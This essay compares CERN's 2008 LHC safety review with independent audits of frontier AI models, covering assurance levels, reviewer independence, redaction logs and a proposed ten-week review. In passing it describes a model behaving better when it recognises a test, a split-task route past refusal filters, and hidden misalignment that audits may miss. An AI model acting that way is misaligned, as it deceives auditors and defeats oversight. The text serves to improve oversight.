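An AI developer could copy much of CERN's review just by changing its own procedures. It could ask a committee that answers to its board for a written verdict, reply to critics by name, and delay a model's release until the committee and the critics had finished. The evidence and its publication are much harder to copy, because outsiders have no data of their own about a new model and a developer cannot safely publish everything it learns about what the model can do.

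| Feature | What it did at CERN | Does AI review have it? | What adopting it would take | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence outsiders already hold | Let critics check the argument without CERN's help | No | Deep access for reviewers the developer doesn't control | Developers hold nearly all the data |
| Full publication | Gave critics the same text as the reviewers | Partly, because developers redact | A public log of redactions, with release dates | Some findings would help attackers or rivals |
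| A committee that answers to the governing body | Gave the Council an opinion that management had not commissioned | Barely; Anthropic's Trust can request a review | A standing panel with its own budget | Few experts have no ties to developers |
| A written verdict | Recorded what the panel accepted and how far each argument reached | Yes, for some of Anthropic's reports | A verdict on each major release | Nobody has to act on it |
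| Replies to named critics | Put answers to specific objections on record | Only when a developer chooses to reply | A public register of objections and answers | Critics cannot be specific about hidden evidence |
| Time to finish before start-up | Left almost twelve weeks for objections | No | A fixed waiting period | Competition and frequent releases |

### Evidence that outsiders already hold

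Cosmic rays were good evidence because they had already caused many collisions more energetic than the LHC's. Magnetic monopoles are a simple case. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) noted that a monopole would knock so many electrons out of atoms that the Earth would stop it, even if a fast cosmic ray had made it. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its chance in each trial is below about 3/*n*. The Earth's survival therefore puts the chance of a monopole disaster over one LHC programme below about 3 in 100,000. The survival of other stars is better evidence, because we would not be here to observe the Earth's destruction, and there are enough stars to push the limit far lower.

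A reviewer who tests an AI model gets far fewer trials. Suppose a developer says that its filters stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and a reviewer tries 300 times to get past them and fails. By the same rule, up to 1% of similar attempts might still work, so people who tried 10,000 times in a year could succeed a hundred times. The reviewer could automate the work and make 30,000 attempts, which would lower the limit to 1 in 10,000. But attackers look for methods the reviewer hasn't thought of, a problem that CERN's reviewers did not have when they relied on cosmic rays.

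Public records of earlier models help a little in judging a new one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) checked the kinds of risk covered in *Frontier AI Auditing* against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI. Such a list shows what went wrong with models already in use, which is weak evidence about a model with new abilities. A developer can make a better comparison when its new model is no more capable than one that people have used widely for a year. The comparison is weakest for frontier models, because few or no earlier models match them. By contrast, physicists had observed cosmic rays with about a thousand times the energy needed to match an LHC collision.

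Outsiders can sometimes check a claim that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A computer-checked proof can help verify the AES attack, which is a subtler speed-up, but human experts often have to confirm that the proof establishes the right theorem.

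A developer can't demonstrate safety in the same way. Working attack code proves that a model can find an attack, but the developer has no equivalent file to prove that the model couldn't find a worse one.

### Auditing as a substitute for public evidence

Reviewers of AI models therefore depend on what a developer lets them see. One of the most detailed proposals for improving this comes from Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to campaign for independent audits, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage and his 47 co-authors want outside auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare their practices with agreed standards, using confidential information. They propose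 four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far to rely on an audit:

| Level | Length | What the auditors see | Could they catch deliberate deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Several versions of a model, plus limited internal information about it | Probably not |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, unredacted safety cases, and staff in several departments | Probably not |
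| AAL-3 | Several years | The model's full inner workings and anything else that worries them | Sometimes |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Yes, by design |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the leading companies in the near future. They think nobody can yet carry out audits at the two higher levels. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research speed came closer to AAL-2, though it covered only one question.

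In a conversation for Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed what they called the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A developer could similarly give auditors a specially prepared model, and a model might also behave better because it recognised the test.

The SPC's panel had between two and seven weeks for its review, about the length of an AAL-1 audit. But CERN could not have misled the panel for long about cosmic rays or white dwarfs, because astronomers elsewhere had made the measurements. Because this evidence was public, a short and fairly light review had some of the protection against deception that Brundage and colleagues expect only from audits nobody can yet perform.

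They also want auditors to examine a whole company, because an audit can be right about one model and wrong about the overall risk. They describe several ways this could happen:

- The auditors clear the best-known product while employees use a riskier model internally.
- The company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool a week after the audit.
- A model refuses a dangerous request in one conversation but helps when a program splits the task into harmless-looking steps.
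- The public service is secure but the model's weights are not, and a thief who takes them leaves the filters behind.

Anthropic made a mistake of this kind when it failed to run its bioweapon filters on contractors' conversations. An auditor who tested only the public product would have found the filters working.

The main disagreement about auditing is whether private access can replace public evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication cannot be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. Cotra objects that the study of AI risk is too young for auditors to have reliable methods. Her objection is strongest for claims about misalignment. An auditor can establish whether a company protects its weights or runs a filter on all its traffic, but there is no agreed way to establish that a model has no hidden aims. A private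 verdict on hidden aims is therefore worth much less unless other researchers can see the evidence. Auditing seems better for checking security and whether a company followed its own rules, while publication seems better for assessing alignment.

Some of the authors would also benefit if developers had to accept audits. Three work at METR and others at Apollo Research, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, all of which could gain work or influence. This does not make the proposal wrong. The authors also acknowledge that auditing could turn into box-ticking and that, if it stays voluntary, careful developers will bear the cost while careless ones avoid it.

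### Who chooses and pays the reviewers?

When the CERN Council's President wanted a second opinion, the Council already had a committee to ask. It had set up the Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) under CERN's founding Convention, and the SPC first met on 3 December 1954, according to CERN's *Archives of Scientific Policy Committee, SPC*. An existing committee is harder to fill with people who will give a convenient answer than one appointed for the review. However, the SPC's duties include advising on research priorities, so its members had reasons to want the research to go ahead.

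An AI company's board could set up a similar committee of outside scientists, with fixed terms, a budget that managers do not control and no say over products. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a natural choice to appoint one. The committee would choose which models to examine, whereas the Trust now has to decide each time whether a review is justified.

Finding members would be harder. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that a supposedly independent United Nations panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. As in particle physics, many of the people who understand frontier AI have worked for its builders or taken money from the builders' funders. A company could include people from other fields, such as statisticians and aviation engineers, who know how safety arguments go wrong.

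Payment creates a conflict of interest even when the reviewer is honest. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after outside auditors had approved their accounts, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an auditor that lost one as a client might lose much of its income. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want standard contracts that prevent a company from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

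One possibility is a levy that every frontier developer would pay into a fund. A public body would assign reviewers and pay them from the fund. Developers would still bear the cost but could not reward a friendly reviewer or drop a critical one.

Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private organisations, partly because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and partly to prevent one institution from having all the power over AI oversight. Governments would set minimum standards, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This nonprofit would be modelled on the body that supervises the accountants of American public companies. The proposal's weakness is that a private auditor cannot force a developer to give it access. A government that left auditing to private firms would still need to pass a law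 requiring developers to admit them.

### Publishing results that could help an attacker

CERN gave up very little by publishing its whole argument, and doing so let readers check its summaries. For example, CERN's web page says that nature has carried out about a million LHC experiments on Earth, whereas the LSAG report gave about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. CERN may have counted each detector's experiment separately for the web page, but anyone who noticed the difference could redo the calculation from the report.

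An AI developer may discover something it should not publish. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so updating one product would not remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

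The statement includes the advice users most need, which is to move to the newer "post-quantum" standards. These rely on different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses, and the companies support the government's call to adopt them faster. But the companies are withholding their methods, the exact dates of discovery, and the names of the affected schemes. This is sensible, because a working attack would be valuable to criminals and hostile governments until the world has changed its systems.

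It also leaves outsiders unable to judge how serious the problem is. The companies write that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", yet they have brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Both would make sense if the attacks were still expensive but likely to become cheaper, but readers cannot confirm that explanation. Two competitors found weaknesses separately, which is some corroboration, though the statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same ones. Incomplete information can also do harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

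Anthropic had publicly described its attacks on HAWK and AES in July, and noted that neither affected any system in use. The two cases suggest a workable rule: a developer should publish a dangerous finding if no system in use is at risk, and otherwise withhold it until users have had time to protect themselves. The December statement gives no date or condition for releasing the rest.

The companies could make the delay easier to trust. They could let a few named cryptographers read the findings in confidence and publish their own view of how serious they are. They could also publish a hash of the full text, a short string of characters that anyone can later recompute from the original. The hash would reveal almost nothing now, but when the companies released the text, readers could confirm that nobody had changed a word. (The companies would need to choose a hash function that their own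 discoveries had not weakened.)

Redactions in ordinary risk reports need a similar record. Anthropic already has to disclose that each redaction exists, and California requires developers to describe what kind of material they removed. A published log could go further and give, for each passage:

- its place in the report and its length
- the reason for removing it, with safety and commercial reasons kept separate
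- whether it would make the risk look higher or lower
- who outside the company has read it
- when the company expects to release it

The US government's index of the records it withheld about its AI testing framework shows that such a log need not reveal much. A dishonest developer could write a misleading log, so an outside reader would have to compare it with the full report.

### The committee that checked OpenAI's proof

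A recent case in mathematics shows what outside reviewers can do when they have the whole argument. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts it released that day "a form of raw research data". The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the results. The physicist David Gross chaired the committee of five that took on the Yang–Mills proof.

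A computer program called Lean can check every logical step of such a proof, so the committee did not have to look for logical errors. The committee's paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on.

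AI safety reviews need the same kind of check. Even if a developer correctly reports that a model passed a test, a reviewer must still check whether the result supports the safety claim. Writing new, harder tests is a good way to do this.

The argument was not public while the committee worked. On 27 October theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted a mathematicians' advisory group that wanted everyone to have the same access. The group said there was no scientific reason for further delay, since OpenAI had finished the computer-checked version. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues published the committee's rules and said they hoped to release that version the following week. Lausson (2026) wrote in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the other 1,147 pages would have to wait.

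On 25 November the committee released everything it still held and marked each item as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still thought a short, fixed delay was worthwhile, because it would let reviewers publish the material with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they decided that the group applying a policy on delays should not also set it, and proposed that physicists discuss the matter openly, preferably through a professional society. The same principle would be good for AI risk reports, where the developer now largely decides what it may leave out.

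Although OpenAI had picked the reviewers, they publicly criticised its work within a month. This suggests that reviewers appointed by a builder can be frank if they have strong reputations of their own and control what they publish. Their job was easier than a safety panel's would be, because a computer had verified the logic, the published proof does not help an attacker, and the theorem will still be true when OpenAI trains its next model.

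### Verdicts and replies to critics

CERN's written verdict was useful partly because it was specific. The SPC named the panel's members, listed the two documents they had received and said which argument would not extend to more powerful colliders. METR's reviews of Anthropic already meet this standard and in some ways exceed it, since they disclose the terms of the work and what the reviewers could not discuss. Brundage and colleagues propose a common structure for audit reports, covering what the auditors examined, their level of assurance, their conclusions and reasons, and their recommendations. The level of assurance would have helped readers of the SPC's verdict most, because they cannot tell from it whether anyone repeated the calculations.

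Management can still exaggerate a careful verdict. According to CERN, its Director-General, Robert Aymar, said on 5 September 2008 that any suggestion that the LHC might present a risk was "pure fiction". Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in accounting, where the public often believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less. A reviewing committee could reduce this confusion by writing the summary that the company must use in its announcements.

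CERN also replied to critics about risks other than black holes. Some people feared that the beam could start a runaway fusion reaction in the block of carbon that absorbs it. CERN answered that fusion needs outside pressure to hold the material together, while the beam strikes the block once from a single direction. Others feared the same reaction in a nitrogen tank in the tunnel, and CERN replied that there were no such tanks. It also pointed to a study of whether the beam could set off an explosion in the liquid helium that cools the magnets. These answers were short and addressed specific claims, so a reader could judge whether they were adequate.

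The exchange with Plaga was also specific, and Giddings and Mangano complained that he had misquoted their paper in a footnote. But CERN then presented the matter as settled on its web page, although Giddings and Mangano's reply had left two points for later. CERN did not help its case by mentioning there that Rössler had a medical degree, or by quoting a Nobel laureate who blamed the rumours on "unqualified people seeking sensation or publicity".

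A developer could easily do better than this by keeping a public list of serious objections, each with a written answer or an admission that it has none. Someone independent would have to choose which objections to include, because a popular AI company might receive thousands. Giving critics enough information to make specific objections is harder. Plaga could quote an equation because he had the whole paper, whereas a reader of a redacted report may only be able to say that it leaves something out. METR could be specific about the flaws in Anthropic's survey because it had seen unpublished material. The developer would therefore also need to answer METR's questions in public, wherever that was safe.

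### A ten-week review of one model

Suppose a developer has trained a new frontier model and its board wants a review as thorough as CERN's. The board's standing committee of 20 outside scientists would choose a panel of five: one specialist each in biological weapons, cybersecurity and model training, a statistician, and an engineer who has reviewed safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power stations. The panel members would publish their financial ties, and none would own shares in the company. A separate red team of two would try to show that the model was dangerous, as Calogero proposed for colliders.

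The panel would receive four documents:

- The safety case, in full and in the version for the public.
- A technical paper on the argument's weakest point, written by an employee and an outsider together, as Mangano and Giddings wrote theirs.
- A list of every model in use at the company, with its permissions and filters, so that the panel could notice if a riskier model was running elsewhere.
- The redaction log.

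The review would take ten weeks:

| Time | Review of the model | What CERN did in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Before week 1 | The board publishes the risk it will accept and the results that would stop the release | Set no limit in advance |
| Weeks 1–4 | The panel tests the model and questions staff, while the red team attacks the safety case | The SPC's panel studied two documents, without a red team |
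| Week 5 | The panel writes its verdict, and the developer may correct only errors of fact | The panel wrote a four-page verdict |
| Week 6 | The developer publishes the safety case, the redaction log and the verdict | Published all the documents in full |
| Weeks 7–9 | Outsiders raise objections and the developer answers them in writing | Answered some critics but had no duty to |
| Week 10 | The board votes on the release and publishes its reasons | The Council "took note" of the SPC's findings |

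The verdict would cover each claim in the safety case separately and explain how the panel had checked it. For example, the panel might report that it had attacked the weapons filters itself and that they worked as described. It might also report that the argument against hidden misalignment relied on tests the model could have recognised. It could then advise the board to release the model with its filters, but not to let it work unmonitored on the company's own systems. The verdict would lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer changed the filters or gave the model new tools. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that an audit's findings expire automatically once their main assumptions stop being true.

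Several of these steps would improve on CERN's review. Kent wanted an acceptable level of risk agreed beforehand, but CERN had none. CERN also assigned nobody to attack the argument, had no rule that critics must get an answer, and recorded no vote. The SPC's panel did not disclose its members' ties to LHC experiments in its opinion. CERN would still do better on publication, because it left nothing out.

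Four weeks may not be long enough for the panel. The Yang–Mills committee needed about a month to assess an argument whose logic a computer had already checked, and METR took eleven weeks to answer one question about Anthropic. CERN had 14 to 19 weeks between the SPC's receipt of the documents and the first beam, and building the LHC took so long that the 2003 Study Group could start on the problem years earlier. Its members already knew the energy of the collisions, whereas a developer learns much of what a model can do only after training it. Reviewers could save some time by testing early versions during training.

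Even a ten-week review would be very slow by the industry's standards. The testing firm Artificial Analysis noted that Google DeepMind's release of 18 November 2026 was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. If each had gone through this review, the panel would still have been working on the first when the fourth was ready. At that pace, the company would have about six reviews running at any time (4/7 of a model a week, multiplied by ten weeks). With five people on each panel, this one company would need about 30 reviewers, more than the SPC has members.

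A developer could reduce the work by asking for approval of a range of models. CERN did something like this when it assessed the LHC for every energy up to its design maximum. The panel would limit a model's abilities and permissions and specify the safeguards around it, and a later model that met those conditions would need only a one-week check. If one of Google DeepMind's four models had needed a full review and the other three only the check, the panels would have worked for 13 weeks instead of 40.

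The panel, not the developer, would have to decide whether a new model was within the range. This might be difficult, because two models with the same scores can behave differently, and tests go out of date quickly, which is partly why Anthropic stopped specifying its own in advance. But the short check would at least let reviewers concentrate on the models most likely to bring new dangers.

The review would also have to start before employees could use the model freely. A review that finished just before the public release could be too late to address the risks of using a misaligned model inside the company. OpenAI already does an internal safety review before employees get this access, and the outside panel could join it.

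If only one developer adopted the ten-week wait, it would fall behind its competitors, which was Anthropic's main argument for dropping its commitment to pause. A law that applied the same wait to every frontier developer in a country would remove much of this disadvantage, although developers abroad could release their models sooner.
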